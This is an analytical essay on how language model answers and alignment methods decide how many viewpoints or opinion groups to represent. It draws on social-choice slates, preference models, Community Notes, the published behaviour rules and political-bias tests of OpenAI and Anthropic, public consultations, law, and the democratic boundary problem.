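When Majer and colleagues asked five models to write as a range of invented people, Gemini 2.5 covered 98 per cent of the aspects, the most of any model, but only 34 per cent of the perspectives, the fewest. GPT-4.1 covered 66 per cent of the aspects and 50 per cent of the perspectives. Gemini mentioned nearly everything that human reviewers mentioned, but seldom combined those points as the reviewers did. A long list of separate opinions can similarly include every argument in a debate and still leave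 out the outlook of most participants. Majer and colleagues report perspective coverage only for five groups, so it is unclear how much this contrast depends on the number of groups.

An answer that gives rare opinions as much space as popular ones can mislead users about how common each view is. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* takes its claims from Reddit threads, and a peer reviewer objected that its method treats a belief found in a few comments much like a far more popular one. The reviewer argued that an Overton window should take popularity into account. The researchers replied that they were following the usual convention for Overton pluralism. That convention is defensible if the aim is to show users the range of views.

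An answer can avoid this by showing how viewpoints relate to one another. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that models should represent these relationships, and criticises lists of opinions for removing views from the social settings that produce them. It proposes basing each perspective on a social role with its own obligations and constraints. That could make a view easier to understand, but a role that nobody has checked with real people could easily become another stereotype.

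A simpler version needs no roles. An answer about car-free streets could present three main positions and describe exemptions for residents and for deliveries as variants of one of them. Adding a third kind of exemption would give readers more detail without giving that side a larger share of the answer. If the answer also included an objection that only one of 60 participants raised, it could include that count so that readers could judge how much weight to give the objection.

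## Representing people without fixed groups

Nine people in bloc C disagree with statement Y, as do nine people across blocs A and B. Dividing people by bloc puts these 18 people in different groups, even though they share a view on Y. Some methods start from shared views and don't assign people to groups. If these methods work, a developer may not need to choose a number of groups.

### Statements that enough people share

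Justified representation is a rule from the study of committee elections. Here it applies to a slate, a short list of statements meant to reflect everyone's opinions. If a slate has s statements for n people, any group of at least n/s people who all agree with some statement has a claim to representation. The slate breaks the rule if no one in such a group agrees with anything on it. With 100 people and ten statements, a group needs ten people, so bloc C has a claim if its members all agree on something. With nine statements, bloc C is too small. The 18 people who disagree with Y have a claim once there are six statements, and applying the rule doesn't require knowing which blocs they come from.

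This basic rule is easy to satisfy. If votes on X and Y are unrelated within each bloc, about 13 of the 18 also agree with X. A slate that includes X therefore meets their claim, even if X has nothing to do with Y.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose a stricter version called balanced justified representation. They treat each statement as a whole outlook and match every person to one statement, with the same number of people per statement, so X can stand for only n/s people, however many agree with it. The slate fails if at least n/s people all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and their own matched statements below it.

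A language model does two jobs in their method: it predicts how a given person would rate any statement, and it writes new statements. The slate grows one statement at a time:

1. Among the people not yet matched, look for the statement that n/s of them would like best, judged by the least enthusiastic of those n/s.
2. Add it to the slate, match the n/s people who rate it highest to it, and set them aside.
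3. Repeat until there are s statements.

To see why this works, suppose ten people would all give some statement a 5, but each is matched with a statement they rate lower. When the first of the ten was matched, all ten were still available, so the model could have chosen the statement they all rate 5. The statement it chose instead must have had at least ten supporters who rated it 5 or more, including that first person, which contradicts the assumption.

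The argument protects only that first person. Once somebody from bloc C has a good match, the other nine are too few to have a claim, and they may end up with statements they dislike. The argument also assumes that the language model does both jobs perfectly.

Matching each person to one of s statements still divides people into s groups of equal size, but it doesn't assume that the population contains s equal camps. A large camp can fill several groups, and a small one can share a group with people who hold similar views.

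### Five statements on abortion

In August 2024 Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about abortion, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce a slate of five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated these statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). They also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written when simply given all the responses and asked for a slate. The researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

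| | Fish and colleagues' method | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People represented "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 | 9 |

Both slates get high ratings, partly because the researchers used people's own ratings to match them to statements. The method's advantage over a single request is small. The last row gives the size of the largest group whose members all gave the same statement from the other slate a higher rating than any of them gave their own matched statement. A group needs 20 members to break the rule, and neither slate has a group close to that size when tested against the other's statements.

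All five people with a complaint about the method's slate felt "exceptionally" represented by a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in every case. A view held by 5 per cent of people has no claim to a place on a slate of five statements, but it would on a slate of 20.

The number of statements thus determines how small a minority can be and still count, and Fish and colleagues take that number as given. If several sizes are acceptable, they suggest producing a slate of each size and keeping the one that scores best on some measure of fit, as analysts do when choosing a number of clusters. Larger slates also require more data. For big populations, the method shows the language model a random sample of people, and in the proof the sample size grows with the fourth power of the number of statements. Going from five statements to ten multiplies it by at least 16.

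The software still uses clusters, but only to generate candidate statements. GPT-4o wrote good consensus statements for people with similar views but was poor at finding such people, so the researchers used balanced k-means, which makes groups of equal size. They also added a few smaller groups, each made up of a randomly chosen person and that person's nearest neighbours. A candidate reaches the slate only if enough people would rate it highly, so a bad grouping does less harm here than in Polis.

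Using a large language model also makes it harder for people to replicate the calculations, which Grossi thinks they should be able to do. He would therefore prefer simpler algorithms for high-stakes decisions. Fish and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which participants vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and the convener adopts the slate only if none of those statements shows that the slate breaks the rule.

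### Proportional shares or full coverage

Grossi suggests that the size of a slate might simply be the number of statements that fit comfortably on a screen. Someone must still decide what the slate should achieve, and he describes two ways to score it. Coverage counts the people who agree with at least one statement. Harmonic scoring adds 1 point for the first statement a person agrees with, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, then totals the points across everyone.

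Suppose each of the three blocs has many statements that only its own members support. With room for three statements, coverage selects one from each bloc and scores 100. Harmonic scoring selects two from bloc A and one from bloc B, which score 50 × 1.5 + 40 = 115. Under harmonic scoring, bloc C is guaranteed a statement only once there is room for ten, with five going to A, four to B and one to C.

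Coverage suits a developer who wants an answer to include every outlook, but it gives bloc C as much room as bloc A. Harmonic scoring reflects how common each outlook is but leaves less common ones out of short answers. For bloc C, the choice of method matters as much as whether there are three statements or ten.

### A budget of words

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, limits the total length of the statements instead of their number. Each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people. With 200 words for 100 people, bloc C could use its share for a 20-word statement. The algorithm first looks for statements that people would rate very highly, then gradually lowers the required rating until it has matched everyone to a statement.

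They also prove how much the guarantee weakens when the language model makes mistakes. If it finds statements with only 80 per cent of the support of the best ones, a group must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to be sure of a claim. Bloc C would then need 13 members instead of ten. If the model's predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, a group's guaranteed rating falls by up to two points, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss.

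Boehmer and colleagues tested their software, PROSE, on patients' reviews of two drugs and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table shows how well people's matched statements represented them, on a scale from 1 to 6. It compares PROSE with a version limited to five statements of any length, and with a clustering method that determined the number of groups automatically and gave each group a share of the words.

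| Texts | Word budget | Five statements | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.14 |
| Birth control, extreme and middling ratings | 3.87 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 3.02 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.76 | 2.79 |

PROSE beat clustering on all four sets of texts with the same number of words, which is direct evidence that a slate can represent people without fixed groups. It also beat the five-statement slates, which were two to three times as long, though its lead over them on the obesity drug texts could be due to chance. The scores came from GPT-4o, not from the people who wrote the texts. In a check against real votes on Polis, 84 per cent of the time GPT-4o's average score was higher for statements a person had supported than for those they had opposed.

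The word budget and the minimum statement length together set a threshold for how many people it takes to get a statement, although Boehmer and colleagues say the budget avoids having to pick the "right" number of statements. The drug experiments allowed 160 words for 80 people, or two words each, and PROSE normally required statements to be at least ten words long. It therefore took about five people, or 6 per cent of the total, to get a statement. PROSE dropped this minimum only at the end, and one slate finishes with the one-word statement "Disappointing." Another setting controls how much detail statements should contain. Raising it makes general statements score worse, which probably divides people into smaller groups.

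The number of statements in a slate is also an unreliable measure of how many viewpoints there are. PROSE wrote 14 statements for the first set of birth control reviews, and two of them say almost the same thing, that the pill works well once the initial side effects "settle down" or "subside". Boehmer and colleagues explain that short statements, each aimed at a few people, often use up the supporters that a longer shared statement would have needed.

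At least this repetition doesn't distort influence. If bloc A splits into two groups with identical opinions, each half controls half of A's words, and bloc C keeps its share. If a developer instead gave every group equal weight, the split would increase A's influence.

### What participants preferred

*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a randomised controlled trial with a nationally representative sample. The trial compared three ways to reduce an online discussion to a few comments: Polis's clusters, a social-choice method that aims to portray all perspectives, and a method based on argumentation theory that aims to keep the comments within each perspective consistent. Participants judged how well the summaries represented their concerns, and the social-choice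 method consistently did better than Polis.

This trial is stronger evidence than GPT-4o's scores because people made the judgments. However, the two summaries differ both in how they select comments and in whether they group people, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of removing groups. Polis might also have done better with a different number of groups. Venkat adds that the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real consultations.

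### People as blends

A developer can also place people on a continuous scale. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, criticise methods in which the designer decides how many kinds of preference matter and what they are. They use the ideal point model from psychology, which treats each response as a point in a space and assumes that people prefer whichever response is closer to their own ideal point. PAL describes each person's ideal as a blend of a few shared prototypes:

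a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Here p₁ to p_K are the prototypes, and the weights w are a person's shares of each prototype and sum to 1. Training learns the prototypes and the space from everyone's comparisons, and learns each person's weights from their own comparisons. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes and the space fixed and learns only the weights. Before the user has made any choices, it can start from earlier users' average weights.

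Suppose there are two prototypes, at 0 and 10 on a line, and someone is 70 per cent the first and 30 per cent the second. Their ideal point is 3, so they prefer a response at 4 to one at 1. A model that assigned them to the nearer group, at 0, would wrongly predict that they prefer the response at 1. Blending prototypes helps most with people who fall between groups, because assigning them to a single group describes them least accurately.

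But somebody still has to choose the number of prototypes, and a blend can't fall outside their range, so PAL would have to treat a person at 13 on this line as if they were at 10. Two prototypes allow people to differ along only one line, three allow a flat surface, and so on. If bloc C differs from everyone else in some other direction, PAL needs another prototype. Chen and colleagues also found that existing preference datasets contain little of the variety they were looking for because strict instructions to raters had removed it, and adding prototypes can't restore it.

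### Agreement across a scale

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, uses a continuous scale for a different purpose. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The aim is to publish notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. In a 2022 paper on the programme, then called Birdwatch, Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter predict each rating as follows:

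rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's general appeal + (rater's position × note's slant)

Training estimates all these terms from the ratings alone. If people at one end of the scale like a note and people at the other end don't, the note's slant explains the difference and its general appeal stays low. The programme published a note if its general appeal was at least 0.4. Gelauff notes that other researchers classify Polis as the version of this idea that uses separate groups.

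Statements X and Y show what the scale can miss. This example counts agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, and ignores differences in leniency. If the scale puts blocs A and B at −1 and bloc C at +1, the average rating of Y is 0.9 at −1 and 0.1 at +1. The formula splits this into a general level of 0.5 and a slant of −0.4, even though 82 per cent of people agree with Y. X has a general level of 0.7 and no slant, so it ranks above Y.

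Now suppose A and B disagree about many other things, so the scale puts A at −1, B at +1 and C in the middle. Both ends like Y equally, so its slant is close to zero and its general level is 0.82. Y wins, and the model treats bloc C's opposition as noise. A second scale could separate C from the others. The choice between one scale and two therefore has the same effect as the choice between two groups and three.

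The threshold of 0.4 is easier to defend than the number of scales, because the operator can publish notes that score above and below it, ask people of different political views whether those notes helped them, and adjust it. But this method selects for common ground, so a view that only bloc C holds will never qualify. The method is better suited to developers who want a single widely acceptable answer than to those who want to show the range of opinion.

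### One model for each person

The most complete way to avoid groups is to give each person a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues note that this takes a lot of data from each person, and that what one person's model learns doesn't carry over to the others.

Written answers may reduce the need for data. In the abortion study, participants answered questions in their own words and rated a few example statements, which took a median of 26 minutes. GPT-4o then used these responses to predict each person's ratings, with an average error of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. This is in effect one model per person, but most chatbot users would not spend half an hour on a single subject.

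Even with better data, people would not get a shared answer. If a chatbot tells a member of bloc A that Y is right and a member of bloc C that it is wrong, each may be satisfied, but neither learns that the other disagrees. Sometimes one answer has to serve everybody, as when a city writes the rules for its public chatbot. The developer must then combine the 100 models. Averaging them selects Y, which has 82 per cent support, over X, which has 70. The max-min rule produces a tie, since at least one person rejects each statement. A proportional slate is another option, but someone has to decide how many statements it contains.

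### Several levels at once

A developer could publish a nested partition, in which each level divides the groups of the level above, instead of choosing one number of groups. For statement Y, the first level would show 82 per cent support. The second would show 90 per cent in bloc A and 74 per cent in blocs B and C together, and the third would show 10 per cent in bloc C. A reader could then see that the 74 per cent figure combines two blocs that disagree. Hierarchical clustering produces such levels directly, while separate runs of k-means may produce groups that don't fit inside one another.

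Nesting works badly when divisions cut across each other. Suppose people split evenly over car-free streets and, independently, over religion. One division has to come first. If the first level divides people by their view on car-free streets, the second level has four groups, and religious people are split between two of them even if they all agree about religion. Each level also needs its own number of groups. Gelauff notes that Polis's software already picks a number of subgroups as well as groups.

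Rankings offer several levels without fixed groups. Grossi describes proportional rankings, in which a group with a tenth of the participants should get about a tenth of the places, wherever the reader stops. The developer no longer has to fix the list's length, but readers still set it by choosing where to stop. If harmonic scoring orders the blocs' statements one by one, the first from bloc C appears in eighth place at the earliest, so someone who reads only five statements won't see it.

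### Numbers that are easier to defend

The length of a slate is easier to justify than a number of groups because it depends on how much people will read, not on how opinion divides. A developer can also set the length by choosing the smallest minority that should have a claim to representation. If that minority is 5 per cent of people, the slate needs 20 statements, or 200 words if a useful statement takes ten. That threshold stays the same however many people take part, whereas the smallest group that BIC could detect in the earlier example fell from 7.6 per cent to 1 per cent as the survey grew. Somebody still has to choose the 5 per cent, but everyone can see and dispute that choice.

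This advantage disappears if a developer presents the number of statements in the slate as a finding about the public. It also disappears if the model can present only one position, because a view is entitled to a place on a one-statement slate only if everyone shares it.

Prototypes and scales have no such link to what people can read. Developers usually add one because it improves predictions, and a small minority hardly affects average accuracy. In the example where bloc C sits in the middle of the scale, a model that predicts agreement with Y for everyone is right for 82 people out of 100. A second scale that separates bloc C would raise that to 90. But if C differs from the others on only one statement in 20, the second scale raises average accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points, and a developer might reasonably leave it out. Checking accuracy separately for the people whom the model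 predicts worst would show how much accuracy they lose as a result.

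## Who sets the number in systems in use

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long description of how their models should behave and train the models to follow it. Both companies want balanced answers on contested questions by default, but neither has publicly specified how many viewpoints a balanced answer should contain. Specific numbers appear in the companies' tests for political bias and in the software Anthropic used to consult the public.

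### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new edition keeps a strong default of approaching questions objectively. Users and developers who build on OpenAI's models can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from a prediction of what they would like to hear.

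In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wrote that, to be objective on a topic with several perspectives, the model should "fairly describe significant views", give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". None of the changes reported in 2026 replaced this guidance with a number. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that edition with the updated one and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

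The 2025 wording sets no threshold for "significant" and doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Suppose 70 per cent of Americans hold a view, but 20 per cent of the model's users worldwide do. If a 300-word answer divided its space by acceptance alone, that view would get 210 words or 60, depending on which group counted. OpenAI also gives no rule for weighing acceptance against evidence when a view is popular but poorly supported. Much of this therefore depends on how the model's training leads it to respond in each conversation.

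The 2025 edition fixes the number of views at one for some questions. The model should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and answer plainly wherever there is no "valid opposing perspective". OpenAI's example of such a question is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

When OpenAI's sample answers set out a dispute, they present two sides. The answer on taxing the wealthy gives the case for and against, and one on affirmative action contrasts proponents with critics. Someone who wants affirmative action based on income instead of race would fit neither side. These examples suggest that two is the normal number, though OpenAI never states this. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 edition have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Deciding whether a third position is significant enough to include is one such case.

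OpenAI's "chain of command" determines who can change the default. OpenAI writes the top-level rules, which nobody else can override. Developers direct their own products within those rules, and users direct the model within both sets of limits. In 2025 OpenAI placed the objectivity default at the user level, where Mowshowitz reports that users can still explicitly override principles. A political campaign could therefore build a chatbot that presents only its own side, and a user could ask for a one-sided argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where the model must not let outside companies' customisation "introduce biases or omissions" that would make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

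The rule against inferring a perspective matters more now that the Spec also covers how the model should use memories and past conversations to understand what people want. Without the rule, a model that had stored information about a user's politics might gradually stop presenting other views, even though the user never asked it to. The rule may not always work, however. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

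### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. By default, Claude should treat people across the political spectrum fairly, give balanced information on contested questions, and generally not volunteer its own opinions on divisive political issues. If a user asks, it should make the best case for most viewpoints. Companies that build products on Claude can adjust these defaults within limits that Anthropic sets. For example, a company that makes a debate practice app could instruct Claude to present only one side.

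The constitution doesn't set a number either, and how many views a model presents depends largely on which questions count as contested. A model could treat statement Y, which 82 per cent of the invented population support, as settled and present one view, or treat it as contested and present at least two. Most people in bloc C would see their view only if the model treated Y as contested.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and let the model use judgment, so a fixed number of views would not fit the rest of the document. It would also suit some questions badly, because people divide differently on different subjects. But judgment is harder for outsiders to check. If Claude presents three views on one question and two on another, nobody can tell from the constitution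 whether it made a mistake.

### Two sides or five slants

To test whether their models are balanced, the companies have to be more specific. OpenAI described its test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), and Anthropic described its own a month later in *Measuring political bias in Claude*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | About 100 | 150 |
| Prompts | About 500 | 1,350 pairs |
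| Positions on each topic | Five, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | Two opposing sides |
| Main grader | An OpenAI model | An Anthropic model |

OpenAI wrote five prompts on each topic: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged. The grader checks each answer for five faults: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, covering only one side of a question that calls for several, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts affected the answers more than charged conservative ones.

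The five slants all lie on a single scale from left to right, so they show whether an answer shifts with the user's politics, but not whether it includes views that are neither left nor right. The check for one-sided coverage could in principle detect a missing third view. However, the grader would need a standard for which views belong in the answer, so OpenAI's grading instructions and the grading model's training would determine how many views are enough.

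Anthropic's test uses nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, and has one pair of prompts for each combination of task and topic. The two prompts come from opposite political sides, and the grader checks whether the model helps both equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 per cent.

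The grader also recorded how often an answer acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 per cent of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28 per cent. A model can therefore earn a high even-handedness score by writing an equally good one-sided essay for each camp. One-sided essays are reasonable when a user asks for persuasive writing, but a high score earned this way is evidence of steerable pluralism and little evidence of whether a single answer covers the range of views.

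A paired test can also miss a viewpoint. In Wu and Bodhwani's example about car-free streets, a pair of prompts from the two extremes would leave out the 30 per cent who want expansion with exemptions. A model could argue badly for exemptions, or refuse to argue for them, and still get a perfect score.

Anthropic could test more positions without changing the method much. If it wrote prompts from the standpoint of each of Pew's nine political groups, it would need 12,150 prompts instead of 2,700. Comparing every pair of groups would take 48,600 comparisons, 36 times as many as now, which would be feasible because a model does the grading. It would be harder to find nine distinct positions on each topic, since several of Pew's groups agree on many questions.

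Two sides may adequately summarise many disputes in American politics, the main focus of both tests, but the choice of two still affects how the companies assess their models. In the same report, Anthropic described training Claude to answer so that a reader could not identify it as conservative or liberal. A model that meets this aim could still favour secular answers over religious ones, or individual freedom over family duty, where those preferences don't follow party lines.

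Anthropic released its test for others to use and reported results from it again when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 later in November 2025. An evaluation can also let the number of viewpoints vary by question, as OvertonBench does, though not always reliably.

### The constitution that 1,000 Americans wrote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

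Polis sorted the participants into two groups. The researchers then ranked statements by the group consensus score and kept those above a cut-off. They merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions that could guide training. They used the groups to filter out divisive statements, so the result was one set of principles for everybody rather than one for each group. The divisive statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

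Several people and organisations influenced the result of two groups. Polis's developers had limited the number to between two and five. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project chose whom to recruit, screened people for some familiarity with AI, wrote about 20 opening statements, decided which proposals to remove and set the cut-off. The participants voted but did not choose how many groups their votes would form.

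These are normal powers for a convener. Gelauff found that conveners of 119 consultations wrote a median of 23 statements before anyone else voted. About half of the conveners whose moderation policy he could establish used strict moderation, which hides every new statement until a moderator approves it. Conveners' opening statements were also more divisive than participants' statements. Among statements with at least seven votes from other people, 70 per cent of the opening statements won majority agreement, compared with 84 per cent of participants' statements. The opening statements can therefore affect which divisions the software finds.

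Anthropic reported high consensus on most statements, even though Polis had found two groups. Neither result is strong evidence of how divided Americans are, because Polis would have split even a largely united public into groups, and broad agreement is common on the platform. In Gelauff's consultations, 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their authors drew more agreement than disagreement.

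The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and compared them:

- The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics.
- People who compared their answers found them about equally helpful and harmless.
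- The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance.
- On a test based on opinion surveys, the two models reflected similar political views.
- On contentious topics, the public's model more often reframed the matter positively, while the other tended to refuse.

The experiment shows that public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. The researchers did not train another model on principles chosen with one group or with three, so the experiment can't show how much the number of groups mattered. They could test part of this without training more models by regrouping the recorded votes and checking which principles would have passed the cut-off.

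### Public input to released models

The model trained on the public's constitution was for research, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from the experiment. In January 2026, a new constitution replaced the earlier list of principles. Anthropic has described feedback on the new document from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but has not described a public vote. No published document shows how much the 2023 consultation still affects Claude.

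In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how its models should behave, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. Participants often agreed with the existing text. Where they disagreed, OpenAI turned their input into proposed changes, then adopted some and rejected others after an internal review. It consulted the public because "the defaults of a model are powerful", even when users can personalise a chatbot.

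This consultation led directly to changes in the rules for released models, so it is the closest successor to Anthropic's experiment. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which disagreements justified a change. The public could influence the defaults but could not require OpenAI to include a particular view or a minimum number of views.

OpenAI has continued to invite comments. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". According to Constantin, when OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, it asked the public where they disagreed with the new balance. The people who respond are unlikely to be a representative sample, and OpenAI has not published a rule for how many of them must share an objection before it changes the text.

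### Neutrality in law

A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for the language models that the federal government buys. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to distort answers in favour of ideological dogmas. The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

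The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to write the two principles into contracts for language models and to obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Agencies that need more detail can ask how a company trained its model and tested it for bias.

Neither the order nor the guidance sets a number of viewpoints. A model could meet the neutrality requirement by presenting two sides of a dispute or nine. The rules also don't specify how an agency should decide whether a view deserves to be included. If vendors submit their own bias tests as evidence, the two sides in Anthropic's test or the five slants in OpenAI's could become the working standard, though no official would have chosen either number.

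The order applies to federal purchases and does not regulate what chatbots tell the public. It could still affect other users if a company sells the same model to the government and to everyone else, but the company could also supply a separate version for the government or change the model's instructions for government use.

The European Union's AI Act does not require chatbots to present a range of political views, but it bans certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and make sure it sufficiently represents the people the system will affect. A general chatbot that answers a question about tax policy would not normally count as high-risk, because its developer doesn't intend it to influence votes.

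The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, including serious harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. A regulator might argue that a widely used model creates such a risk if it consistently leaves out minority views. The text is unclear on whether that argument would succeed, and it includes no method for deciding how many views are enough.

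## Who should set the number

Suppose the 100 people in blocs A, B and C are choosing rules for their city's public chatbot, and the city adopts any statement with majority support in every group. It adopts statement Y if there are two groups but not if there are three. No law sets the number of groups, so somebody has to decide, and the outcome matters most to the ten people in bloc C.

### Five decisions

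Setting the number involves at least five decisions, which different people could make.

| Decision | What it settles for the city |
|---|---|
| Population | Whether to count only residents, or also commuters and visitors |
| Criterion | What entitles a group to count separately, such as a minimum share of the population |
| Permitted range | The lowest and highest number allowed, such as one to six |
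| Number | Two groups or three |
| Appeals | Who hears people who think the city has left them out or put them in the wrong group |

Each decision limits the later ones. If the city counts only registered voters and half of bloc C can't vote, bloc C shrinks to five people out of 95. A rule excluding groups below 10 per cent would then remove it before anyone had discussed whether to have two groups or three.

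Researchers often pay little attention to the population. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026. Only four met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism against people's judgments, and all four treated the population as a single group. Such tests may show how well a model covers the views of a country as a whole, but not the range of views within one of its minorities.

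Once someone has fixed the population, the criterion and the range, the number can mostly be calculated. For example, if the criterion is that every opinion group with at least 5 per cent of residents counts, an analyst still has to choose a method for finding the groups, but doesn't have to decide whether 5 per cent is fair. Most of the moral disagreement is about the criterion, so who sets it matters more than who calculates the number.

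### A vote cannot settle who may vote

The city could ask residents to vote on the number. Suppose blocs A and B want two groups and bloc C wants three. If each person has one vote, the two-group option wins by 90 to 10. If any change needs a majority in every group, the number already in force survives, because bloc A would block a change from two to three and bloc C would block a change from three to two. The vote then gives no reason to prefer either number.

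Political philosophers call the general difficulty the boundary problem. David Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that a democracy needs a rule about who may take part before it can decide anything. If another democratic body makes that rule, someone has to decide who belongs to that body, and so on without end.

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed two principles for deciding who should have a say. In 1970 he wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in it, and in 1989 that the voting public should include all adults subject to its binding decisions. The first principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin argued that avoiding this circle requires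 including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean nearly everyone in the world.

Miller doubts that being affected by a decision is enough to earn a vote on it. A job applicant has a lot at stake in an appointment and is entitled to fair consideration, but not to a seat on the selection committee. Similarly, visitors may be entitled to have the city's chatbot describe their needs fairly without being entitled to vote on how many groups the city recognises.

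Miller prefers including everyone subject to a decision, because laws backed by force shape people's lives and a vote gives them some protection. This principle applies better to a resident whose housing application goes through the city's chatbot than to someone who can close a commercial app. It may also extend across national borders. A chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, edited by Fung and Gray (2024), argues that living near one another was only ever a proxy for frequent, wide-ranging, deep and reliable interaction. By that standard, a daily user abroad has a stronger claim to influence a model than a non-user who lives next door to the developer.

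For individual decisions, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang et al., 2026) offers a more manageable test. It counts a group as a legitimate stakeholder if a decision materially affects the group's welfare, rights, institutional role, authority or obligations. In the paper's example of a suspected hospital data leak, the stakeholders are patients, compliance officers, the board and a contractor. The test is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which may affect millions of people slightly and a few severely.

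Beckman, Maltais and Hultin Rosenberg (2019) argue in *The Demos and Its Critics* that exclusions become harder to criticise if we accept that the boundary problem makes every choice arbitrary. If no boundary could be legitimate, denying women the vote would be no worse in this respect than denying it to infants. The regress shows that voting can't justify the starting point, but some starting points may still be better than others.

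Miller suggests judging boundaries by whether they promote political equality and solidarity, and by how the resulting body is likely to behave. He warns that including a minority may not change any outcome. Adding bloc C to an electorate of 90 people who support two groups doesn't change the result. So even when people are included in the population, someone still has to decide whether they also count as a group.

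### Developers, deployers and conveners

One argument for letting developers decide is that they know best how many groups their data can support and how a different number would change the model's answers. They are also responsible for the model's mistakes, and it seems unfair to blame them for a choice that others made.

But a statistician can tell the city only that its sample is too small to describe a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, not whether that group deserves a hearing. The people affected also can't vote a developer out. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) observe that most earlier alignment work relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines written by a few developers and researchers.

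Unhappy users can switch to a competitor, but this protects large groups better than small ones. If everyone in bloc C left, the company would lose ten of its 100 users, but it would lose more if accommodating C drove away one in eight of the others. A rival might still find it profitable to serve people whom larger companies neglect, so competition offers some protection, but not enough to justify leaving the criterion to developers.

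The organisations that deploy a model or convene a consultation can claim to know the setting. A hospital and a city council serve different people and face different disputes, so a number that suits one may not suit the other. Miller makes a similar point about political bodies, noting that Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not health services.

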